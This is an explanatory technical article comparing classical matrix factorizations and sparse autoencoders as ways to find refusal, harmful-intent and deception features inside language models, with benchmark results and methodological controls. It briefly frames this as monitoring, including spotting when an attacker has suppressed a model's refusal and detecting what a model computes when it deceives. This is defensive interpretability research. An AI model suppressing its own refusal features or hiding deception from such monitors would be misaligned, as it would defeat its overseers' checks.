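# Classical matrix factorizations and sparse autoencoders as ways to find safety-relevant features in language models

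## What activations, features and decompositions are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make this prediction, it computes many intermediate values, which interpretability researchers examine to work out what the model represents. Some of this research is aimed at safety. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb must compute something that distinguishes that request from a harmless one. If researchers can locate it, they may be able to monitor it or notice when an attacker has suppressed it. They hope to do the same with a model's representation of a user's harmful intent, and with whatever a model computes when it deceives.

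The usual tool for finding these features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained to break a model's intermediate values into simpler parts. Classical matrix factorizations, which break tables of numbers into simpler parts, are much older. Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from 1901, and Jeffrey Elman applied it to the internal states of a small recurrent network in 1991. PCA and its relatives need no neural encoder and usually take less compute to fit. Anyone choosing a method needs to know whether these older methods find features for refusal, harmful intent and deception as well as SAEs do.

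### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass one running vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, attention heads add information from other tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result. Ignoring some rescaling, the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in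 the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Inside the MLP block, a matrix expands the vector into a longer list, a simple function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to the vector's original length. A typical function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Since the function treats every neuron separately, a single neuron is a reasonable place to look for a meaning. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights around it to match, and get the same computation.

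Single neurons are also hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are the main reason researchers moved from searching for features in neurons to searching for them in directions.

### Features, directions and superposition

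From here on, "feature" means a property of the text or of the model's state that the model represents internally, such as the passage being in French or the request being dangerous. A direction is a vector in activation space along which researchers assume a feature varies. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that token. If this is true for refusal, projecting an activation onto the refusal direction measures how strongly refusal is present, and adding the direction to the activation should make the model more likely to refuse.

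Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, which seems right, since there are known exceptions. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and a single direction can't describe a circle.

Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so any additional features must have directions that overlap with others. This overlap causes interference, where a readout for one feature also picks up a little of the overlapping features. This interference is manageable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one token.

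Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the model stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ makes a mistake only when both features are on. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. A linear readout can therefore score poorly even when the feature is present.

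Superposition remains a hypothesis in real language models. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, since they can occur even when there are as many neurons as features. For example, two orthogonal features will each appear in both of two neurons if the features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues therefore use the term only when the feature directions overlap and some decoder can recover the features.

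The hypothesis matters for the choice of method because several classical methods return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. If a model has a hundred thousand features, those methods cannot give each its own direction. This is a good reason not to use them to catalogue every feature, but a weaker reason not to use them to look for a single feature such as refusal, because even a short list of directions may include a good one for it.

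### One form for every method

Collect the activations of n tokens as the columns of a matrix X, with d rows. A decomposition is any method that approximates this matrix as a product:

X ≈ DZ

The dictionary D has d rows and k columns, and each column is a learned vector. Z has k rows and n columns and holds the scores, which measure how much of each learned vector goes into each token's activation. A component is one learned vector together with its scores. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more vectors than the activation has dimensions (k > d). L0 is the average number of components with a nonzero score on a token.

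Before language models, researchers had already recognized that many methods share this form. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) treated PCA, k-means clustering, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse dictionary learning as one family. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) adds SAEs to this family and describes the methods as differing only in their constraints.

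| Method | What it assumes about D | What it assumes about Z |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Columns at right angles, at most d of them | Any real numbers, uncorrelated across components |
| k-means | Any vectors (the cluster centres) | One score of 1 per token, all others 0 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Linearly independent columns, at most d of them | Scores statistically independent and non-Gaussian |
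| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | Any vectors | No negative entries |
| K-SVD | Unit-length columns, usually overcomplete | Few nonzero scores per token, of either sign |
| SAE | Usually unit-length columns, overcomplete | Few nonzero scores per token, none negative, computed by a trained encoder |

The constraints largely determine which dictionary a method finds, because many dictionaries can give the same product DZ. For any invertible k-by-k matrix R, DZ equals (DR)(R⁻¹Z), so a different dictionary DR with scores R⁻¹Z reconstructs the activations exactly as well. Only the constraints can rule out these alternatives, and they often do so incompletely. Rocchi and colleagues point out that small changes in an SAE's sparsity, size or training can produce a very different dictionary with similar reconstruction error.

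Tighter constraints also reduce reconstruction accuracy. For a given number of components, no linear method reconstructs centred data better than PCA. Thomas Fel and colleagues cite this classical theorem in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), where they also describe NMF as a relaxed form of k-means in which a token can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Plain NMF requires non-negative data, but residual-stream activations have many negative entries, so most NMF work on language models uses semi-NMF.

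A sparse autoencoder replaces the free choice of Z with a formula. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies x by a matrix W, adds an offset b and sets negative results to zero. Each entry of z is the score of one latent, the usual name for a component of an SAE. The decoder, on the second line, adds up the dictionary vectors in proportion to their scores, plus an offset c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the average over many tokens of

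‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the scores, and λ sets the price of sparsity. A penalty on the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The sum of the scores is a workable substitute with two side effects. Training could cheat by making every score tiny and every dictionary vector long, so researchers fix the length of the vectors at one. The penalty also pushes down the scores of latents that ought to be active, a bias that later SAE designs try to remove.

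K-SVD has no encoder and finds each token's scores by solving a small optimisation problem. An SAE computes them with one matrix multiplication, which restricts the scores it can produce.

### Directions that need labels

None of the methods in the table uses labels. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can use a more direct method. The difference-in-means direction is the mean activation on examples with the concept minus the mean activation on examples without it. For refusal, this could be the mean over requests the model refuses minus the mean over requests it answers. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled activations. It learns a weight for each coordinate and outputs a probability that the concept is present.

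Difference-in-means misses a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average. A probe may detect something that only accompanies the concept, such as violent vocabulary in a set of harmful requests. High probe accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information, because a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random weights.

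These two are still the baselines for both SAEs and classical factorizations. A dictionary's components are unnamed, so the common way to find the one for refusal is to score them all on labelled refusals and keep the best. The same labels are enough to compute a difference-in-means direction in a few seconds. If the chosen component detects and steers refusal no better than that direction, the decomposition has added little for this concept, except perhaps a finer breakdown of it. According to Barez and colleagues, supervised methods often perform better when labels exist. However, supervised methods cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label.

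### Four meanings of "finding" a safety feature

Papers that report finding a refusal feature, or a deception feature, do not all mean the same thing by it.

The weakest meaning is alignment, meaning that some component points roughly the same way as a reference direction, typically the difference-in-means. Alignment is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 is far higher, but it still leaves 91% of the component's squared length perpendicular to the reference. Real activations are also concentrated in some regions of the space, so high cosines occur by chance more often than they would between random directions. The reference is also only an estimate, and a direction that steers refusal need not be the only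 way the model represents refusal.

A component detects a concept if its score separates examples with the concept from examples without it, on text that was not used to choose the component. To test steering, researchers add the component's direction to the activations while the model runs, or clamp it to a fixed value, and check whether the model's output changes in the expected way. A component can do one well without the other. A model's activations may contain detectable information about harmful intent that later layers do not use, and a direction may make the model refuse every request even though it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones poorly.

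The most demanding meaning is discovery, which requires that an analyst without labels would have noticed the component and understood what it was by going through the components and the texts on which they score highest. Using labels to pick the best of sixteen thousand latents is not evidence of discovery. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of information in an activation up to a faithful account of the mechanism. Alignment, detection and steering roughly correspond to levels on this scale, but discovery does not, because it depends on the analyst as much as on the direction. Yet the case for unsupervised methods rests chiefly on discovery, since a person with labels has an alternative for alignment, detection and steering.

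### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what each method's constraints do. Three unit vectors in the plane, w₁, w₂ and w₃, point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each represents a feature. On every token exactly one feature is on, with strength 1, and each is equally likely. The data then consist of three points at the corners of a triangle. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues observed small networks learning this arrangement. By their measure, each feature in a triangle has two thirds of a dimension to itself.

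PCA finds the axis along which the data vary most. The mean of the three points is zero, so their covariance matrix is the average of the products wᵢwᵢᵀ. These products sum to 3/2 times the identity matrix, a case of the general rule for evenly spread vectors in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). The covariance matrix is therefore half the identity, and the variance is ½ along every axis. PCA can reconstruct the data perfectly with two components, but so can any pair of perpendicular axes, and in a finite sample the pair PCA returns depends on noise.

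ICA returns at most two components, so it must miss at least one of the three features. With this covariance, the two components are at right angles while the features are 120 degrees apart, so at most one component can match a feature. Whether one does depends on the criterion ICA uses. Many versions look for axes with an unusual fourth moment, but here the fourth moment is 3/8 along every axis, so it doesn't distinguish the features from other directions. The third moment does vary, and it peaks exactly at the three features. ICA's independence assumption also fails, because when one feature is on, the others are off.

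K-means with three clusters puts a centre on each point and recovers all three features without error. This works only because one feature is active at a time. If each feature switched on and off independently, the eight possible combinations would land on seven different points, which three clusters could not cover. Seven clusters could, but three of the centres would then represent pairs of features.

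Semi-NMF with three components fits the original data exactly, but infinitely many incorrect solutions do too. If the three true vectors are rotated together by any angle, every data point is still a non-negative combination of the rotated vectors. A 60-degree rotation makes each component point directly away from a feature. Because the three true vectors sum to zero, w₁ equals −w₂ − w₃, so the reversed dictionary reconstructs w₁ from two components with a score of 1 each. This dictionary and the true one both have zero reconstruction error, so that error can't be used to choose between them.

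Sparsity distinguishes the true dictionary from the reversed one. The true dictionary needs one active component per token and the reversed one needs two, so the penalty in the SAE's loss is λ for the first and 2λ for the second. If each token uses only one of three dictionary vectors, with a non-negative score, the vectors are determined up to order and length, so the dictionary recovers the features. An SAE's one-layer encoder can compute the scores. With the features as its weights, it maps w₁ to 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The penalty then reduces the remaining score from 1 to 1 − λ/2.

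Labels showing when the first feature is on make its direction quicker to find. The mean activation is w₁ when the feature is on and −w₁/2 when it is off, so the difference is 1.5w₁, which points exactly in the direction of w₁.

The sparse dictionary also has trouble when features co-occur, though less than k-means does. When the first two features are on together, the activation is −w₃, and the same encoder returns ½, ½ and 0, which is the right pair at half strength. When all three are on, the activation is zero, the same as when none is. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder of any kind can tell those two cases apart in this arrangement.

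## Testing whether a component detects a concept

To test whether a component detects a concept, a researcher has to pick a layer, decide whether to read one token or average over the whole text, choose a measure of separation, and set how many components each method can use. Any of these decisions can shift a score by a few hundredths, and some published gaps between methods are no larger than that. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing the results may unintentionally choose the test that suits a favoured method.

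Choosing each method's best result on the test data can make a method look better than it is. This nearly misled Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks. According to a blog post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs at first seemed to win on some of the noisiest datasets, but the researchers had selected results in this way. When they chose the method on separate validation data instead, as anyone without the test answers would have to, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the early wins were probably luck. Fixing the tests before fitting any method guards against this error.

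### How well a useless component can score

Luck of this kind grows with the number of components a researcher searches. Suppose there are n labelled examples, half of them with the concept, and a component whose scores have nothing to do with the labels. Its correlation with the labels on those examples will not be exactly zero. It will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Among N independent components of this sort, the largest correlation is about

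√(2 ln N / n)

With 200 examples, the formula gives 0.21 for 100 components and 0.31 for 16,384, a common SAE width. These values are slightly too high, and the true averages are closer to 0.18 and 0.28.

The AUC, a more familiar measure, is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.31 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68. Someone who searches a 16,384-latent SAE for deception with 200 examples can therefore expect to find a latent that appears to detect it moderately well, even if no latent is related to deception.

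Testing the chosen component on new examples reveals the mistake. On 200 new examples, its correlation averages zero and rarely exceeds 0.14. Using more examples in the search also helps, but slowly. Lowering the chance level for 16,384 components to 0.1 takes about 1,900 examples. Going from 100 components to 16,384 only doubles the number of examples needed to keep the chance level the same.

The formula probably overstates the problem for real SAEs. Many latents are near-duplicates, so the effective number of independent tries is smaller than the width. A latent that fires on fewer than about 9% of the examples also cannot reach a correlation of 0.31, even if every example it fires on has the concept. A researcher can avoid the formula's assumptions by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search many times, which gives the chance level for that dictionary. This check matters for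 weak components and small sets of labels, but a component with a correlation of 0.8 does not need it.

### SAEBench

The standard test suite for SAEs is the eight-metric *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on middle layers of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs use the penalty on the sum of scores. TopK SAEs keep only the largest scores on each token, and BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit across a batch of tokens. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction without the rest.

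| Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts from the scores of a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for general latents that fail to fire where a more specific latent has taken over, such as a "starts with S" latent that misses some S words |
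| RAVEL | Swap latents between two entities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and check that only the intended fact changes |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to dangerous biology and check that other knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete latents for an irrelevant property, such as gender, from a biased classifier's input |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier suffers |

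Sparse probing is the most direct test of detection. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, explain it with AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. To test for the topic "World", the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the language model on each article and collect its activations at one layer.
2. Convert the activations to component scores and average each score over the article's tokens.
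3. On the training articles, rank the components by the difference between their mean score on World articles and on all others, and keep the top k.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those k scores.
5. Measure its accuracy on articles it has not seen.

SAEBench repeats this for 35 yes-or-no tasks drawn from five datasets, with k set to 1, 2 or 5. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. SAEBench measures accuracy on the held-out test examples, so the selection effect does not inflate it. The tasks cover professions, product categories, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics. These are all general concepts, and a method that detects them well may still do badly on refusal or deception.

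Karvonen and colleagues use PCA as a baseline, fitting it on 200 million activations and treating each principal component as a latent. This gives perfect reconstruction, but nearly all of the 2,304 components for Gemma 2 2B are active on every token. They plot PCA's results but give few numbers. Their main finding about PCA is that the SAEs' lead over it in sparse probing grows substantially as k goes from 1 to 5. The case for SAEs over PCA is therefore weaker when you want a single component per concept. SAEs are clearly ahead of PCA on automated interpretability.

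Probing single raw coordinates of the residual stream gives an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE beats this by a clear margin. The SAE designs perform similarly on sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs tend to lead at the usual sparsity levels, but the old ReLU design gives the best one-latent results of all when more than 200 latents are active per token.

Averaging scores over an article could handicap PCA, because its scores have both signs and a component that is strongly positive on one word and strongly negative on another can average to zero. Liu and Han avoid this by splitting each signed component into a positive and a negative half before averaging. PCA still did worse than both public SAEs and ICA in their tests, so cancellation does not explain its weakness. The ranking step has a different flaw, which is that it compares raw mean differences, so a component with large scores can outrank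 one that separates the classes more cleanly.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced TPP, which measures whether different concepts occupy different components. This is a stricter test of a decomposition than sparse probing. For a set of classes, such as five professions, researchers train one linear probe per class on the model's activations. For each class, they find the components that contribute most to its probe, set those components to zero, rebuild the activations, and run all the probes again. The score is the average loss of accuracy in the targeted class's probe minus the average loss in the others. If deleting 20 components for "attorney" lowered the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' by 0.02, the score for that class would be 0.18. The language model generates no text during this test, so TPP shows what the components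 contain but not whether the model uses them.

All the newer SAE designs beat ReLU SAEs on TPP. Scores were highest with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the range in which researchers usually find latents interpretable. Scores fell as dictionaries grew wider.

### Probes on latents and probes on activations

Sparse probing compares decompositions with each other. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked whether an SAE helps someone who wants to detect a concept and already has labels for it.

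Their 113 datasets cover topics such as the sex of historical figures, front-page headlines, grammatical errors, cancer types and programming languages. A few, such as toxic chat messages and hate speech, are closer to safety, but none concerns refusal or deception. For each text, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The baselines were five classifiers trained on that activation: logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The SAEs were public and had up to a million latents.

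The "quiver of arrows" comparison selects the method with the best validation AUC for each dataset and records that method's test AUC, once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs shows how much the SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines.

With plenty of balanced data, validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This was unsurprising, since logistic regression needs little help when labels are plentiful. The researchers expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. They tried four:

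- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Distribution shift: eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance through translation.

Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Under label noise and distribution shift, validation data are no longer reliable for choosing a probe, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe did worse on average.

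A single latent detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but it failed under distribution shift. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent fired on the English phrase but not at all on the French one. A latent for harmful requests could have the same defect, and a test in one language would not reveal it.

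The study also found that the measured advantage of SAE probes depends heavily on the baseline. Probes on last-token latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest score across the whole text raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baseline the whole text too, using a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

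They found something similar when they used latents to look for faults in the datasets. One latent separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Ordinary logistic regression led to the same conclusion when they ran it over other text and looked at where it scored highest, so the discovery did not require an interpretable method. The SAE did keep one advantage in a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

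A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that using one layer for every task is unfair to SAE probes. A concept may occupy a few latents at one layer and many at another, and this spreading hurts a probe limited to a few latents much more than a probe on the full activation. The objection has some force, since Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. But they also chose which SAEs to use partly by looking at test results, which gave the SAE probes a small advantage.

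The result is convincing for concepts that have labels. For these, a plain probe on the activations should be the default detector, and a decomposition should be added only if it improves on the probe. The study provides little evidence on whether an SAE or PCA would have led someone to a concept without labels. It also doesn't compare the SAE with another unsupervised method, since its PCA baseline feeds up to 100 components into a classifier rather than testing whether any single component represents the concept.

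### Untrained models and random directions

Without labels, researchers often rely on automated interpretability, which scores how well a description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. If the description predicts this well, the latent seems to mean something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

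The experiment used TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings (each token's starting vector), and others had random embeddings too. In a further control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then used the descriptions to pick out activating tokens.

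In the largest model, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained one. The noise control scored near chance. The trained network's advantage was clearer in small models.

This is probably because a random network still passes on which word it received. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on one particular word, which is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

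A high average interpretability score is thus poor evidence that an SAE, PCA, ICA or any other decomposition has found something the model learned. SAEs on trained models may still find nontrivial latents, as the difference in spread suggests. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B and found that sparse probing, unlike interpretability scores, clearly separated SAEs trained on the real model from SAEs trained on a random one. Even so, a probe on the random model's full activations reached 84% accuracy, against 94% for the trained model, because much of the information these classification tasks require is already in the input words.

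In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the dictionary vectors at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so that each latent read a random direction, and trained only the thresholds and dictionary vectors. In a milder version, they let the dictionary vectors change but kept each vector's cosine similarity to its random starting point above 0.8.

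On Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, the best of these restricted SAEs came close to normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent. The mild version still leaves room for learning, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a vector's squared length free to change. The stricter versions are more informative because they leave less room. With about 225 active latents per token, random dictionary vectors matched the trained SAE's sparse probing score of 0.70. Random encoder directions reached 0.65, the same as single raw coordinates in SAEBench.

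Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Unlike the selection effect, these matches survive held-out testing. By the earlier formula, with dimensions in place of examples, the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.10 with any given target. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions and the averages of two classes lie ten standard deviations apart along the target. The best random direction still separates them by one standard deviation, which is enough for 69% accuracy on new text. It detects the concept, although no learning was needed to find it. The comparison should therefore include random directions as a separate method.

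### Which metrics are reliable

If random dictionaries score within a few hundredths of trained ones, the metrics' precision matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six metrics, including sae-probes, a variant of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

Chanin scored the same public SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He then used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

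| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 |

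By this standard, a single run of each SAE could not establish the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found in sparse probing. The gap of about 0.07 between this SAE and single raw coordinates is large enough to take seriously. TPP with 50 deleted latents is almost useless for comparing single runs, because the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested the metrics on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known feature directions. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations and checked whether those that came closest to the true directions also scored best. For sparse probing they mostly did, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features the SAEs had room to learn. For TPP with ten deletions, the correlation was −0.03 on those features and 0.42 on rare features that the SAEs were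 too small to represent. A valid metric should show the reverse pattern. SCR did reasonably well with ten deletions, but with 500 its correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even with ten deletions, a perfect dictionary made of the true directions had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin also found that TPP scores with 50 or more deletions fell during training for every SAE he tested, although an SAE should improve as it trains. He recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The *SAE Bench* software still offers both, alongside sae-probes. Liu and Han, who report good TPP results for ICA, cite his audit and treat TPP as only one of several diagnostics.

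Sparse probing can also fail to show which SAE is better. When probes used 16 latents, nearly every synthetic SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the SAEs' dictionaries differed considerably in quality. Chanin also trained four variants of one Matryoshka design with three training seeds each. On ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

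These are problems for people who fine-tune SAE designs. They may be less serious when comparing PCA with an SAE, because the two differ much more than two variants of one design. Chanin found that the metrics broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all on similar ones (0.08). He audited only SAEs, so it is uncertain how well this carries over to classical methods.

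### Controls for a fair comparison

The classifier should be allowed to read the same number of components from every method. The number it can choose from also affects the comparison. PCA on Gemma 2 2B offers 2,304 candidates and a wide SAE offers 65,000 or more, so the SAE has many more chances to contain a good one. That is a legitimate advantage if the goal is simply to find the concept. To learn whether SAE directions are individually better, a researcher can draw random subsets of 2,304 latents and compare those as well. Deletion tests should also account for dictionary size, because deleting 20 components removes 0.9% of the PCA basis but only 0.03% of a 65,000-latent dictionary.

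Selection and final scoring should use different data. In practice this takes three sets of examples: one for choosing components and training probes, one for choosing among methods, layers and settings, and one for the reported result. For a safety concept, it makes sense for the last set to include some examples unlike those in the other two, such as requests in another language or style, because the "living room" latent would have passed any test in English.

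The test should include as many random directions as learned ones and put both through the same steps with the same labels. If the best of 16,384 random directions detects harmful requests with an AUC of 0.80, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 is only slightly better than a random direction chosen the same way. The usual supervised baselines, difference-in-means and a probe on the full activation, should also use the same labels.

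Finally, each method should be run with several seeds. PCA returns essentially the same components each time on the same data, but k-means, ICA and SAEs start from random values and can give different results. The average score should be reported with both the spread across fits and the spread across repeated evaluations, because either can be larger than the difference between two methods.

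## Testing whether a component changes what the model writes

A component that detects refusal well still needs a separate steering test. The simplest form of steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the component's direction and α is the steering strength. With an SAE, researchers usually detect a concept with a latent's encoder weights and steer with its decoder vector. They can also clamp the latent and leave the other latents' scores alone.

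### Why good detectors can steer badly

Even when later layers use the information that a component detects, the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for producing it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the strength of the concept plus the strength of an unrelated property, and the second is the strength of the unrelated property alone. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the exact strength of the concept, so a probe would learn the weights (1, −1). Adding that vector to an activation strengthens the concept but also weakens the unrelated property. If the unrelated property is equally strong on average with and without the concept, the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), and adding it changes only the concept.

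Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared what activates latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B with how those latents affect the output. A latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". In contrast, a latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" tokens, which do not overlap with the tokens that activate it most. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

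Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. Both measures use the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector promotes most when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest as the next word. If its rank is r, its probability p and the vocabulary size V, they compute

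(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity without steering. In a random sample of 100 latents per layer, early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Late layers had the reverse, and few latents scored high on both. Choosing a latent by the texts that activate it can therefore lead to one that steers badly.

### How AxBench scores steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the main steering benchmark, tested SAEs, prompting, fine-tuning and several supervised directions on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are language-model-written descriptions of SAE latents from the website Neuronpedia. Typical concepts are rental services, layout attributes in interface design and mathematical roots.

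The positive examples for each concept were GPT-4o-mini's answers to ordinary instructions, written to include the concept. The negative examples were the tested model's normal answers. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. Detection was tested on about 72 more examples, including difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense.

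To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (c), whether it relates to the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose an answer gets 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. With a fluency rating of 1, it would be 1.5. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept's name.

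Wu and colleagues choose the strength separately for each method and concept, using five of the ten instructions. They compute the reported score from the other five.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes a prompt asking for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
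| LoRA | Trains small matrices added to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the mean of the negatives | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent whose description defined the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with labels | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
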